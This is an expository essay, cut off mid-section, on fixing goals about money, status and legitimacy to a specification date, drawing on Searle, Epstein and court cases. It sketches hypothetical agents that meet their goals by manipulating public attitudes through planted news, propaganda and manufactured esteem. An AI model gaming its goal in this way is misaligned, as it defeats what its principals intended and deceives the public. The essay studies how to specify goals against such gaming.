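# Fixing a goal about money, status or legitimacy to what people counted as such when the goal was set

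## Why goals about money, status and legitimacy can be met by changing minds

A social kind is a kind of thing that exists partly because of people's attitudes and practices. Money is the usual example. Others include marriage, property, public office, the high status of a person whom others honour, and the authority of a government that its citizens regard as rightful. Gold and tectonic plates are not social kinds, because they would be what they are even if nobody had ever thought about them. Social ontology, the branch of metaphysics that studies social kinds, covers both what social things consist of and how their categories come into being, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018).

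An agent is anyone or anything that pursues a goal, such as an employee or a company. An agent that wants more gold has to find it or buy it. If it persuades everyone that lead is gold, it still has only lead. An agent that wants more money can also try to get people to treat something it already owns as money. If enough of them do, that thing becomes money and the agent has met its goal. Whoever set the goal probably didn't have this in mind.

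### Searle's account of money

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known explanation of how attitudes can turn paper into money. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) begins by distinguishing observer-independent facts, such as the gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon, from observer-relative facts, which could not have existed without conscious beings. It is an observer-relative fact that a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, because the paper's physics and chemistry are not enough to make it one. People also have to think of it as money.

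Searle illustrates the step from physical objects to social ones with a parable about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out by its size, but over time it decays until only a line of stones remains. People still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. Anyone could step over the stones, which now keep people out only because people accept that they have a certain status. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls this kind of function a status function. He draws the same contrast between a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, and a banknote, which can't pay for anything by its physical structure alone.

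When acceptance becomes regular, it takes the form of a rule, "X counts as Y in context C". For American money, the rule is roughly that bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. Searle, in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, calls such rules constitutive because they make possible the thing they govern. Checkmate could not exist without the rules of chess, whereas people could drive cars without a rule about which side of the road to use. On this account, a note is money because it fits a rule that people collectively accept. Its status as money brings powers, chiefly the right to buy things.

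A person can be wrong about money, even though it would be worth nothing without human attitudes. As Searle points out, someone who takes a twenty-dollar bill for a ten is mistaken. For the same reason, a forger who fools a shopkeeper has not literally made money, because the shopkeeper has only been misled about where the note came from and the rule for what counts as money is unchanged. One person also cannot change the rule just by deciding to. *What is anchor individualism?*, a commentary on later work in this field, gives the example of someone who privately decides that university presidents may from now on perform marriages. The decision has no effect because, according to the commentary, the change would require a valid act of legislation and widespread recognition that the act is binding. An agent that wants to alter what counts as money must therefore influence a great many people,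 or the institutions whose decisions those people accept.

Money does not require paper either. Searle at first assumed that it required some kind of currency, but later gave up the assumption. A society could keep all its money as numbers in a record, so that a purchase lowers the buyer's number and raises the seller's. How much money an agent has would then depend on which record people accept as authoritative.

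### Anchors and grounds

We can ask why a banknote is money, and also why the conditions it meets are the ones that make something money. The philosopher Brian Epstein separated these questions in *The Ant Trap* (2015), and his vocabulary is useful for describing what an agent changes when it changes minds.

The criterion for money at a given date is the set of conditions that something must meet to count as money at that date. The grounds are the facts by which a particular thing meets the criterion. The anchors are the facts, often attitudes and practices, that make this criterion the one in force. Guala, in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, applies the terms to Searle's example. The ground of the note's being money is that the Bureau issued it, and the anchor is that people collectively accept the rule, which explains why issue by the Bureau matters. Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian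 Epstein's The Ant Trap*, shows the need for an anchor by asking why the notes that Hasbro prints for Monopoly are not dollars. Searle would answer that people have accepted the Bureau, but not Hasbro, as a source of dollars.

Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, likens the grounds to what a word means and the anchors to whatever gave the word that meaning. You can check whether a cat is on a mat without knowing the history of English. But if that history had been different, the sentence "a cat is on a mat" might have meant something else.

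The banknote is only an illustration, and philosophers who use it acknowledge its limits. Hawley calls it a "toy example" that leaves out the complications of real cash and economic confidence. Epstein (2018), in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks*, writes that he used Searle's treatment of money "merely as an example for illustration" and that collective acceptance is not an adequate theory of anchoring. He thinks different social kinds have different sorts of anchors. Italic type, for example, is anchored more by the billions of slanted letters that printers have already produced than by any rule.

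Accounts of money differ. Guala argues that being issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing makes something a dollar, which is only one currency. On his view, money in general is whatever serves as a medium of exchange, store of value and unit of account. Cigarettes have served these functions without any bureau issuing them. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, hold that something is money if people typically acquire it to benefit from the lower transaction costs that result when everyone acquires the same thing to exchange. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, argues that money depends on a larger institutional structure, so acceptance directed at money alone cannot explain it.

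These disagreements affect what an agent would have to do to change what counts as money. If Guala is right, people must trade and save in the new tokens, not just agree to a new rule. If Mäki is right, the agent would presumably have to work on banks and courts as well. But the difficulty remains on every account, because what people believe, expect and do helps to settle what money is, and an agent that can change those things can change what money is.

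### Three goals

Suppose an investor gives an agent a fund and tells it to hold as much money as possible, expecting it to trade, lend and invest. These activities would give the agent more notes or bank balances that meet the existing criterion for money. Instead, the agent prints ten million paper slips at trivial cost, then uses advertising, planted news stories and a few friendly officials to get people to accept them, first in shops and eventually for taxes. Once the slips are generally accepted, they are money, and the agent holds more of it than anyone else. Unlike a forger, who lies about whether a note meets the existing criterion, the agent need not misstate where the slips came from, because it has changed the criterion so that they meet it. The investor hoped for a well-managed fund but instead has a large stock of slips, which may not buy much because there are so many of them.

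An agent that changes people's attitudes can also harm those people. Leezenberg (2011) observes that when people stop believing in the value of money or the legitimacy of a president, the result can be hyperinflation or revolution. An agent that wanted the largest share of a country's money could pursue it by ruining confidence in the money everyone else holds.

The next agent has the goal of gaining high status in a town that honours people who heal the sick. The person who set the goal expects the agent to become a good physician, or to do something else the town already admires. The agent could instead meet the goal by getting the town to admire what the agent already has, such as a large house or a loud voice.

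The philosopher Ásta's theory of conferred properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is a useful model of status. On this theory, a thing has a conferred property because of people's attitudes towards it, as a baseball pitch becomes a strike when the umpire calls it one. Ásta applies the theory to gender and race, and holds that the same person may have one gender conferred at home and another among friends. High status seems to fit the model at least as well. Status differs from money, though, because it can depend on what people think of the particular person. A physician's high status may consist partly in the neighbours' esteem for that physician, whereas nobody's opinion of a particular banknote is among the grounds of its being money. The town's general view that healing deserves honour is then an anchor, and the neighbours' esteem for this physician is a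 ground. An agent seeking high status as a healer could change the general view, or leave it alone and spread false stories about its own cures.

The last agent is a council that the founders of a republic have given the goal of keeping the government legitimate. They expect it to make sure that elections take place on time and that ministers obey the courts. The council could instead persuade citizens that a responsible government postpones elections in difficult years, and that good judges do as ministers ask. Citizens would then still believe in the government's right to rule, although the government had stopped doing what the founders cared about. Whether the council has met its goal depends on what "legitimate" means.

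### Two senses of legitimacy

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, used the word "legitimacy" descriptively. He wanted to explain why people obey their rulers, and classified systems of rule by the belief that supports them, which might be a belief in the sanctity of tradition, the extraordinary gifts of a leader or the legality of enacted rules. In this sense, a government is legitimate if people believe that its power is rightful, and a researcher can find out whether they believe it without deciding whether they are correct. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate if its power *is* rightful, so a researcher would have to decide whether people are correct.

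Searle gives a reason to think such attitudes matter to any government. He argues that all political power comes from below, because it consists of rights and duties that exist only as long as people recognise them. In his view, communism and apartheid collapsed when large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance, and an occupying army that people obey only from fear has force but no political power. Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, objects that Searle has generalised from democracies, and that collective acceptance does not explain dictatorial or totalitarian regimes. The objection may well succeed against Searle's claim about power. It is weaker against Weber's concept of legitimacy, since a regime that survives on terror alone is not legitimate in the descriptive sense, however long it lasts.

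Recognising a government's powers is also different from believing that it came by them properly. Searle said in 2002 that some Americans thought George W. Bush had become president illegitimately, but that nearly all of them still recognised the powers of the office. A council that secured such compliance would have kept the government working without yet producing the belief Weber had in mind.

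Persuasion alone can make a government legitimate in the descriptive sense, by making people believe it is entitled to rule, but not in the normative sense. Suppose that a government imprisons its critics, and a skilful campaign convinces every citizen that it is entitled to do so. The government is now legitimate in the descriptive sense, by definition. But if universal belief also made it legitimate in the normative sense, a whole population could never be wrong about its rulers, and a citizen who came to think "we have all been deceived" would be contradicting herself, which she plainly is not. The campaign did not change whether the imprisonments were justified. What people think does matter on theories that base the right to rule on consent, but these theories generally require people to consent freely and with some understanding of what they are agreeing to, and a campaign of deception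 does not produce that kind of consent.

An agent would gain nothing from propaganda if its goal were legitimacy in the normative sense. But people disagree deeply about what makes power rightful, and no survey or document settles the matter, so anyone who has to check the council's work is likely to fall back on what citizens believe. Money and status may not even have a separate normative sense. It is hard to see how the slips could be accepted everywhere and still not "really" be money.

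A different safeguard is to always judge the goal by the criterion in force on the day someone set it (the frozen reading), rather than the one in force at the time of judging (the current reading). Slips that did not count as money on that day then add nothing to the agent's total, however many people it persuades to accept them. But a new currency that a parliament lawfully introduces would add nothing either, and if a town came to honour its nurses as well as its physicians, the agent would still use the old list. It is an open question whether the protection is worth these drawbacks.

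## What it means to fix a goal to a date

An instruction to hold as much money as possible is incomplete until someone decides which day's criterion for money applies. The frozen and current readings differ on which day that is, and some notation makes the difference exact.

Let C(a) be the criterion for money in force at date a. Let t be the date on which someone judges the agent's results, and let s be the specification date. Write V(a, t) for the amount the agent holds at t that meets C(a). Then:

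- on the frozen reading, the agent's total at any date t is V(s, t);
- on the current reading, the agent's total at any date t is V(t, t).

On the specification date the two totals are equal, because t and s are the same day. After that, they can differ only if the criterion changes. The agent's wealth can still change under the frozen reading, since V(s, t) rises when the agent earns more of the notes that counted as money at s and falls when it spends them.

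If a goal can only be met or missed, V(a, t) is either yes or no. Suppose the founders of the republic counted a government as legitimate only if it held elections on time. On the frozen reading, their council fails as soon as it postpones an election, even if every citizen has come to approve of the delay. On the current reading, the council succeeds if the citizens' new criterion allows the delay.

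### The grid

The two dates in V(a, t) can vary separately, so the possibilities form a grid. Each row applies the criterion from one date at every date of judgement. Date 0 is the specification date.

| Criterion in force at | Judged at date 0 | Judged at date 1 | Judged at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | V(0, 0): frozen and current | V(0, 1): frozen | V(0, 2): frozen |
| Date 1 | V(1, 0) | V(1, 1): current | V(1, 2) |
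| Date 2 | V(2, 0) | V(2, 1) | V(2, 2): current |

The frozen reading is the top row, and the current reading is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Epstein, answering Hawley's comments on *The Ant Trap*, draws a similar contrast between "horizontal" contexts, where we apply our own categories to another society, and "diagonal" ones, where we use that society's own. Anthropologists call the first approach etic and the second emic.

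The cells below the diagonal apply a later criterion to an earlier date, as when a historian judges a medieval king by modern law. The cells above it apply an earlier criterion to a later date, as a frozen goal always does once the specification date has passed.

### Old notes, new notes and tokens

Suppose that at date 0 the agent holds 100 notes, each worth one unit, and that only these notes qualify under C(0). Consider two possible situations at date 1.

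In the lawful reform, parliament replaces the currency. The central bank withdraws the old notes, which stop being money, and issues new ones. The agent still has its 100 old notes and has earned 40 new ones. In the manipulation, the old notes stay in use. The agent still has its 100 old notes and has talked people into accepting 1,000 tokens it made itself, so both the notes and the tokens count as money.

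| Case | Holdings at date 1 | Current reading | Frozen reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful reform | 100 old notes, 40 new notes | 40 | 100 |
| Manipulation | 100 old notes, 1,000 tokens | 1,100 | 100 |

The frozen reading gives a sensible total after the manipulation, because it leaves out the tokens, which are not what the investor wanted. After the reform it gives an odd total, because it counts the agent's 100 notes that no shop will take and leaves out the 40 that would buy something.

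A careful drafter can't keep the frozen reading's good answer and get rid of its bad one, because both come from the same property. V depends only on a criterion and on what the agent holds, not on how C(0) gave way to C(1). Swapping the histories therefore leaves the totals unchanged. Suppose parliament had lawfully issued the tokens as a second currency, and the agent had earned 1,000 of them by honest trade. The current total would still be 1,100 and the frozen total 100. Or suppose a rival had spread lies to destroy confidence in the old notes, and had got people to use the new notes instead. The current total would still be 40 and the frozen total 100.

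The investor presumably wants a total of 40 after the reform and 100 after the manipulation. Neither reading gives both numbers. Anyone who wants both has to judge whether the criterion changed in an acceptable way.

### Adding "as we actually are"

Philosophers have faced a similar choice when defining properties by how people respond to them. *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa 2006) illustrates it with colour. On one familiar definition, a thing is red if it is disposed to look red to normal human perceivers in normal viewing conditions. If human eyes had developed so that ripe tomatoes looked grey to everyone, "normal human perceivers" would be people with those eyes, and by this definition tomatoes would not be red. Realists about colour would rather say that the tomatoes would still be red but people would be unable to see it.

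They can get this result by adding a few words to the definition, so that a thing is red if it is disposed to look red to normal human perceivers *as they actually are*, in normal conditions *as they actually are*. The definition then depends on the eyes people actually have, even when we are talking about a situation in which they have different ones. This is called rigidification, after Saul Kripke's term "rigid" for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world, meaning every complete way things might have been.

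For any word that we might define by people's responses, there is then a pair of definitions:

- Flexible: x is *f* if and only if x is disposed to produce a certain response in us under certain conditions.
- Rigid: x is *f* if and only if x is disposed to produce that response in us, as we actually are, under those conditions, as they actually are.

Both definitions may be true of the world as it is, so we can't use ordinary examples to work out which one captures the meaning of the word. López de Sa's test is to imagine a situation that fits one definition but not the other, describe it without using the word, and then ask whether the word applies.

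The main example is "funny". *The Simpsons* is disposed to amuse us. In an imagined world otherwise as much like ours as possible, people's sense of humour has changed so completely that the programme is no longer disposed to amuse anyone. It would still amuse us as we actually are, so it is funny in that world by the rigid definition but not by the flexible one. López de Sa thinks most of us would say it is not funny there, and concludes that "funny" is flexible. López de Sa accepts that we could instead say the programme is still funny and the people there are just unlucky, but thinks most of us don't want to talk that way. The test only brings out such inclinations, so readers with the opposite inclination will get the opposite result.

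Under the flexible definition, whether something is funny depends on what people are *disposed* to find amusing when they pay attention, so *The Simpsons* can be funny even if a tired viewer doesn't laugh. Similarly, one evening's applause probably would not give an agent high status, even under the flexible definition. The agent would have to change what people are generally inclined to honour.

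López de Sa puts "fashionable" and "cool" on the list of words that hardly anyone would take to be rigid, and the test bears this out. Imagine a world in which everyone admires powdered wigs and laughs at jeans. Jeans are not fashionable there, although we, as we actually are, like them. "High status" is not on the list, but it seems to behave the same way. If our physician had lived in a town that honoured only wrestlers, we would say that the physician had low status there, and perhaps that the townspeople had poor judgement. We would not say that the physician had high status without anyone noticing. (López de Sa goes on to argue that even "good" is flexible, drawing on David Lewis's theory of value and a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, but that claim is much more controversial.)

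Someone who tells an agent to gain high status, and says no more, has probably asked for the current reading, since that is how people ordinarily use the words. On the frozen reading, the agent must be the sort of person the town would have honoured on the specification date. An agent could achieve that while everyone around it looked down on it. Such a goal is coherent, but whoever sets it has to spell it out.

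The phrase "as we actually are" doesn't quite fix the date either. The word "actually" excludes people in merely possible situations, but it still includes the townspeople an agent has spent ten years influencing. Only the present tense of "are" ties the phrase to the specification date, and someone who reads the instruction ten years later might take "are" to refer to the day of reading. It is safer to write the date into the goal.

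### Epstein and Schaffer on war criminals

One might still doubt that a criterion can apply to anything once people have stopped accepting it. If a social kind exists because of people's attitudes, it seems odd to apply it where those attitudes are missing. Epstein and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer have debated how it can apply there, and their main example is the war criminal.

Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines the trial of Ratko Mladić, the general accused of ordering the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. His lawyers could dispute the grounds by arguing that he never gave the order, or dispute the criterion by arguing that ordering a massacre is not a war crime. To settle a dispute about the criterion, a judge has to look at the criterion's anchors, which include treaties, statutes, past cases and the customs of states. Epstein thinks it is probably false that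 war crimes can happen only in a war, even though it sounds like a truism, and that it would take research into customs and court decisions to find out.

The anchors of "war criminal" are mostly modern, but we apply the term much more widely. Genghis Khan ordered the slaughter of the people of Nishapur in 1221, more than seven centuries before the Geneva Conventions of 1949, yet Epstein holds that he was a war criminal. Epstein thinks he would have been one even if the world had ended in 1500, before anyone could write the conventions. He says the same of an imaginary brother, Chuck, who existed only in that shorter history and committed similar atrocities. Epstein calls kinds like this "universal tools", which we set up in one place and can then use anywhere.

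Epstein argues from this that anchoring and grounding are different relations. The modern conventions help explain why Genghis Khan is a war criminal. But the world that ends in 1500 has no such conventions, and on the usual understanding of grounding, the grounds of an ordinary fact must obtain in the same world as the fact. So the conventions can't be among the grounds of his being a war criminal in that world. They must help explain it in some other way, which Epstein calls "anchoring".

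In *Anchoring as Grounding*, Schaffer (2019) maintains that anchoring is just a kind of grounding. He agrees that there could be war criminals in a world without the conventions, so he needs another explanation of how this is possible. According to Epstein, he offers two explanations.

One possibility, Schaffer suggests, is that "war criminal" contains a hidden reference to a rule. Being a war criminal is then a relation between a person and a rule, and the rule can come from another time, place or world. Similarly, whether someone is taller than Schaffer depends partly on Schaffer's height, even if that person lived in 1940. Genghis Khan is a war criminal in the world that ends in 1500 because of how his acts there relate to our rule.

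Epstein objects that social properties don't look like relations of this sort. When we search for lamps in different places and periods, we don't change our standard for lamps. A society with different practices might have set up a different category, "shlamps", but then its members would look for shlamps. Epstein also objects that Schaffer has no principled way to say which rule fills the hidden place. It might be our rule, the rule of the people we are describing, or perhaps a neighbouring society's, and we would have to switch between them from case to case. Epstein thinks the conditions for being a barista stay the same whether we look for baristas in Italy or in ancient Egypt.

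Schaffer's alternative explanation is that "war criminal" got its meaning by stipulation, as when a mathematician defines a new term. The conventions would then explain why our word means what it does, but they would not be part of what makes Genghis Khan a war criminal. Epstein replies that law does not work this way. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, looks like a definition of war crimes. But Article 21 recognises sources of law outside the written statutes, which would make no sense if Article 8 had settled the matter by stipulation.

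Epstein adds that some kinds behave like "war criminal" although nobody has defined a word for them. Americans have a taboo against eating dogs, rats and most insects, and Epstein suggests calling these "un-American food". In a world with rats but no Americans, the rats would still be un-American food. Stipulation can't explain this, because the category existed long before there was a word for it. Epstein reports that Schaffer now finds the stipulation view less convincing for a different reason. The philosopher Asya Passinsky pointed out that, on Schaffer's own account, stipulated kinds would not count as socially constructed at all.

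In *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, Raven (2024) accepts Epstein's examples for the sake of argument but denies that they call for a special relation of anchoring. Raven starts from a puzzle about Socrates. In a world where Socrates had never been born, nobody could say anything about him in particular, not even that he didn't exist, yet we can truly say of that world that he doesn't exist there. Philosophers say that such a claim is true *at* that world but not *in* it. Raven suggests that the rules for war criminals work similarly, in that once people have actually set them up, they can hold at a world where nobody ever did. The events that set them up can be their grounds in the ordinary sense.

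Raven admits that this does not fully explain how the rules come to apply so widely. For the frozen reading, though, the dispute about metaphysics matters less than Epstein and Schaffer's agreement on the example. Both allow that a criterion can apply where nobody accepts it.

### Other worlds and later dates

The dispute is about other possible worlds, whereas a frozen goal is about later dates. Epstein separates the two because grounding can cross times and places. A mark is a footprint partly because a foot struck the ground earlier, and a person is president partly because of earlier votes. A philosopher who counts anchors among the grounds can therefore say that the conventions of 1949 help ground a fact about 1221, so Epstein needs the world that ends in 1500, where those conventions never exist.

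A goal with a specification date raises only the easier question. When the agent is deciding what to do, and later when anyone judges it, people's acceptance of the old criterion is already a fact about the past of the world in which the agent acts. The agent may compare a future in which it trades honestly with one in which it spreads its tokens, but both futures have the same history up to the specification date, so they share C(s). The agent might tamper with the records of C(s), but it can't bring about a future in which C(s) was never in force.

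The distinction between applying our own criterion and applying the local one carries over from the dispute to goals, as does the observation that both make sense. Epstein's argument for a separate relation of anchoring does not carry over, but the frozen reading doesn't depend on it.

Schaffer's hidden rule may also be more useful for writing goals than for analysing words. "Money by the criterion of 1 January 2030" states the rule explicitly, and Epstein's complaint about rules that jump around becomes a practical warning against leaving it unstated. If the agent could choose the criterion at the date of judgement, it would give the wrong answer in both cases. After the lawful reform it would choose the frozen reading and claim 100 instead of 40, and after the manipulation it would choose the current reading and claim 1,100 instead of 100.

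### Why "money" differs from "war criminal"

"War criminal" is easy to read as a frozen term because we use it to judge people who may not accept our standard. If its meaning followed local opinion, a government could stop its generals from being war criminals by persuading everyone that massacres are permissible. Suppose that by 2100 every state has repudiated the Geneva Conventions, and a general then orders a massacre that the public applauds. Many people today would readily call that general a war criminal. They would be applying a present criterion to a later date, which is how a frozen goal works.

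Even here, the frozen reading is optional. Hawley points out that calling Caligula a war criminal sometimes makes sense only as a claim that he broke the laws of war of his own day, if there were any. Many historians think that modern categories explain little about the past, and prefer categories that the people they study could have used. Ordinary speech also allows both approaches. *Against Conventional Wisdom* (2020) argues that some expressions shift the linguistic conventions by which we judge what is true in a situation we describe, especially when speakers are discussing which conventions to adopt. Philosophers have usually assumed that we always judge by our own conventions, even when the people in the situation follow different ones. But if someone says "if we counted whales as fish, the biggest fish would be a mammal", we understand the remark and don't object that whales are not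 fish.

With money, the current reading seems more natural. Hawley gives the example of a dollar bill that survives the end of humanity. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing still produced it, so its grounds are intact, but Hawley finds it perfectly sensible to say that it will no longer be a dollar, because nobody will be left to accept it. Like a frozen goal, this case pairs an earlier criterion with a later date of judgement, but here it seems natural to use the criterion of the later date instead. Hawley adds that we could equally well hold our present anchors fixed, in which case the bill would still be a dollar. But people mostly want money to buy things, and they can't do that with a note nobody will take. Similarly, if we ask how much money a Roman merchant had, we want to know about Roman coins, and it would be silly to answer "none" because the merchant had no dollars.

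"Money" may also be hard to freeze because its criterion may well depend on what people do at the time of judgement. A criterion can itself refer to times. Epstein gives the example of insider trading, which American law has recognised since 1934, but only for trades from then on, so someone who traded on inside information in 1933 was not an insider trader even by the criterion of 1934. He leaves open whether being a dollar depends on a thing's function, its features, its history or how someone produced it. The example of the notes and tokens assumed that C(0) admitted only the old notes. If C(0) instead admits whatever people generally accept in payment at the time of judgement, the tokens meet it as soon as people accept them, and the frozen total after the manipulation is 1,100, the same as the current one.

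## What exactly is held fixed: the items, the rule, the concept, the judges or the procedure

The frozen total after the manipulation can be 100 or 1,100, depending on what C(0) admits. On the specification date nobody had a reason to choose between the two versions of C(0), because they gave the same total. So a goal that refers to "what counted as money on 1 January 2030" names a date without saying what the date fixes. It could fix any of five things:

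- **The items**: the particular things that counted on that date, and nothing else.
- **The rule**: the conditions that picked those things out, such as being a note that the central bank issued.
- **The concept**: the general idea behind the rule, such as serving as a medium of exchange.
- **The judges**: the verdict that people of that date would give on a new case.
- **The procedure**: the method by which people could properly change the rule on that date, such as an act of parliament.

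Judges face this ambiguity when they apply old statutes. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018, full text on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court had to interpret the word "money" in a 1937 Act that taxes railway workers on their "money remuneration". Some railways had begun to pay employees partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a set price. The court held, by five votes to four, that stock options are not money.

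Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave "money" its ordinary meaning in 1937. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought nothing in the Act suggested that Congress wanted to trap the word in a "monetary time warp". He pointed out that cowrie shells were once money and that employers may one day pay their workers in Bitcoin. Gorsuch replied that "money" in the Act must always mean a medium of exchange, but that what qualifies as one "may depend on the facts of the day". Electronic transfers of pay may have been uncommon in 1937, but they would count now. Breyer's warning is a good objection to fixing the items that count as money, but Gorsuch avoided it by fixing the meaning of the word instead.

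How general the definition was would matter a great deal to the investor's agent. The majority's full definition was currency that a recognised authority issues as a medium of exchange, but its reply to Breyer mentions only the medium of exchange. Stock options fail both versions. The agent's tokens meet the shorter one once shops accept them, but fail the longer one unless people also recognise the agent as an authority. Dictionaries from the 1930s could not settle which definition to use, because Breyer had some too. One of his defined money to include any property "viewed as convertible into money", and Gorsuch objected that baseball cards and snow globes would then be money.

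The difference between a rule and a concept also appears outside money. Guala distinguishes a particular currency from money in general, and he makes the same distinction for marriage. Some conservatives have argued that a contract between two people of the same sex can't be a marriage. Guala answers that this was true of marriage as Italian law then defined it, but not of marriage in general. He also thinks that asking whether Genghis Khan was a war criminal combines two questions. One is whether Genghis Khan meets our conditions for being a war criminal, which he does. The other is whether his society had an institution that did roughly the same job as ours, and Guala thinks it didn't. Something close to such an institution existed by 1474, when a court of the Holy Roman Empire convicted the commander Peter von Hagenbach for his troops' atrocities at Breisach.

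### The three goals under each version

Suppose the investor's agent has got shops to accept its tokens, the status-seeking agent has got the town to admire its large house, and the council has persuaded citizens to approve of postponed elections. The table gives the result for each goal under each version.

| What the goal fixes | Are the tokens money? | Does the owner of the large house have high status? | Is the government that postpones elections legitimate? |
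|---|---|---|---|
| Items | No, but neither are genuine notes printed the next day. | No, and nor does anyone else who was not on that day's list. | Yes, if it is the same government that counted on that day. No clear answer once a new government takes over. |
| Rule | No, if the rule requires issue by the central bank. Yes, if it requires only general acceptance. | No, if the rule requires healing the sick. Yes, if it requires only the town's esteem. | No, if the rule requires elections on time. Yes, if it requires only the citizens' belief. |
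| Concept | Yes, because they serve as a medium of exchange. | Yes, if high status is simply being esteemed. | No, if legitimacy is rightful power and the delay is wrong. |
| Judges | No clear answer. People of that day might go by who issued the tokens or by whether shops take them. | No, unless the town already admired large houses. | Probably not, but no clear answer in an emergency that nobody had imagined. |
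| Procedure | No, unless parliament authorises them. | No answer, because a town has no procedure for changing what it honours. | No, unless someone properly amends the constitution to allow the delay. |

Fixing the items excludes the tokens and the large house, but it makes the goals almost useless. An agent that was not on the town's list can never gain high status, even by becoming an excellent physician. The council's government was on the list, so the government counts as legitimate whatever it does, and the council can meet its goal by doing nothing while ministers imprison their critics.

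### Attitudes as the standard and attitudes as an ingredient

The result of fixing the rule depends on whether the rule itself mentions people's attitudes. Attitudes can matter to a goal in two ways. They are the *standard* when they help put a particular rule in force, as the town's respect for healing makes healing the way to gain honour. They are an *ingredient* when a thing satisfies the rule only if people have a certain attitude towards it, as is the case if having high status just is being esteemed. In Epstein's terms, attitudes that serve as the standard are anchors, and those that serve as an ingredient are grounds.

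Suppose a town honours healers, and an agent gets it to honour the owners of large houses instead. Fixing the rule defeats this plan, because the agent still has to heal people to gain high status. But suppose the rule was always that a person has high status if the townspeople esteem that person. Fixing this rule doesn't stop an agent that wins their esteem with flattery and advertising, because the agent meets the rule without changing it.

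The notation from the grid of dates can make this exact, with attitudes in place of criteria. Let E(a, t) be "yes" if people with the attitudes of date a would esteem the agent as it is at date t. If the rule is simply that esteem confers high status, then:

- when the goal fixes the rule, the agent has high status at t if E(t, t) is "yes";
- when the goal fixes the judges, the agent has high status at t if E(0, t) is "yes".

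An agent that spends ten years working on the town's opinions can change E(t, t), but it can't change E(0, t) that way, because the attitudes of date 0 are in the past. Fixing only the rule at date 0 doesn't protect the goal from this influence, because as long as the town keeps the same rule, the test is E(t, t), just as it is under the current reading. López de Sa's phrase "as we actually are" fixes the judges, as E(0, t) does.

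Legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense is the clearest case of a rule that includes people's attitudes. Even if the founders fix that rule as it stood in 2030, an agent can satisfy it in 2040 by using propaganda to make citizens believe in the government. Money is harder to classify, because a rule about who issues notes need not mention acceptance, while a rule about media of exchange almost has to. Some rules are mixed. If high status as a healer requires both healing people and being admired for it, the agent can manufacture the admiration but still has to heal people.

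Fixing the judges prevents the agent from succeeding by manufacturing esteem, but someone then has to work out what past people would have said about things they never encountered. Suppose the agent becomes a heart surgeon in a town that had never heard of transplants when the goal was set. If we imagine telling the townspeople only that this person cuts hearts out of the dead and sews them into the living, they will probably be horrified. If we imagine them meeting the patients who recovered, they may well honour the surgeon. Their verdict depends on how much we imagine telling them, and while too little information leaves them judging in ignorance, enough explanation may change the attitudes that the goal was supposed to fix.

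### Dworkin's parent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1972, in The New York Review of Books, that many lawyers had misunderstood what a general word fixes. He was replying to President Richard Nixon, who wanted "strict constructionists" on the bench, meaning judges who would enforce the law as it is and not bend it to their own convictions. Dworkin thought the lawyers on Nixon's side relied on a crude theory of meaning. In its narrower form, the theory fixes the items, so the US Constitution's guarantee of "due process of law" rules out only the official acts that the framers had in mind as violations. The wider form fixes the judges, here the framers themselves, so the guarantee also rules out acts they would have thought were violations if they had considered them.

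Dworkin's counterexample is a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent could give examples of unfair conduct but did not mean only those, because the children will meet situations the parent could not have foreseen. The parent may also be wrong about an example. If a child later convinces the parent that an act the parent had thought fair was unfair, the parent will say that the instruction covered the act all along. Dworkin says the parent is appealing to the *concept* of fairness and not to a particular *conception* of it, which is a theory of what makes acts fair or unfair.

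The parent could instead have laid down a conception, by listing controversial cases or by telling the children to use Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to settle hard ones. The parent's own views would then determine what the children had to do. A goal that fixes the rule fixes something close to a conception in this sense.

Dworkin applied the distinction to the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishment". Capital punishment was standard when the clause was adopted, so if the framers had laid down their own conception of cruelty, the clause would allow it. If they appealed to the concept of cruelty, judges have to decide for themselves whether execution is cruel. They may get it wrong, since Dworkin insists that they have a standard to meet and can't simply do as they like. A court that comes to think execution is cruel has not changed the clause, just as the parent who learns from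 a child has not changed the instruction.

This makes fixing the concept attractive to anyone who wants a goal to keep up with moral improvement. It also offers some protection against manipulation. The parent in Dworkin's example gives their own opinion no special standing, so a child who tricks the parent into calling a theft fair has still acted unfairly. The same goes for a council that fools every citizen. However, somebody still has to apply the concept, and the child or the council can try to manipulate that person.

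The protection also depends on there being a right answer that isn't settled by what people accept. Dworkin acknowledged that courts can use the Constitution's moral clauses in this way only if moral principles have "a certain objectivity", which a sceptic about moral rights will deny. Even if moral principles are objective, that doesn't help with money, because tokens that every shop takes really are a medium of exchange. Fixing the concept would therefore have protected the founders but doesn't protect the investor. It can protect a goal of high status if the goal is to deserve honour, but not if it is to receive it.

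### What a 1964 statute fixed

The Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) shows how much people can disagree about a fixed standard even when they accept the same date. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" sex. Three employers had allegedly fired workers simply for being gay or transgender, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Title VII protected those workers. The majority opinion and both dissents used the ordinary meaning of the words in 1964 as their standard.

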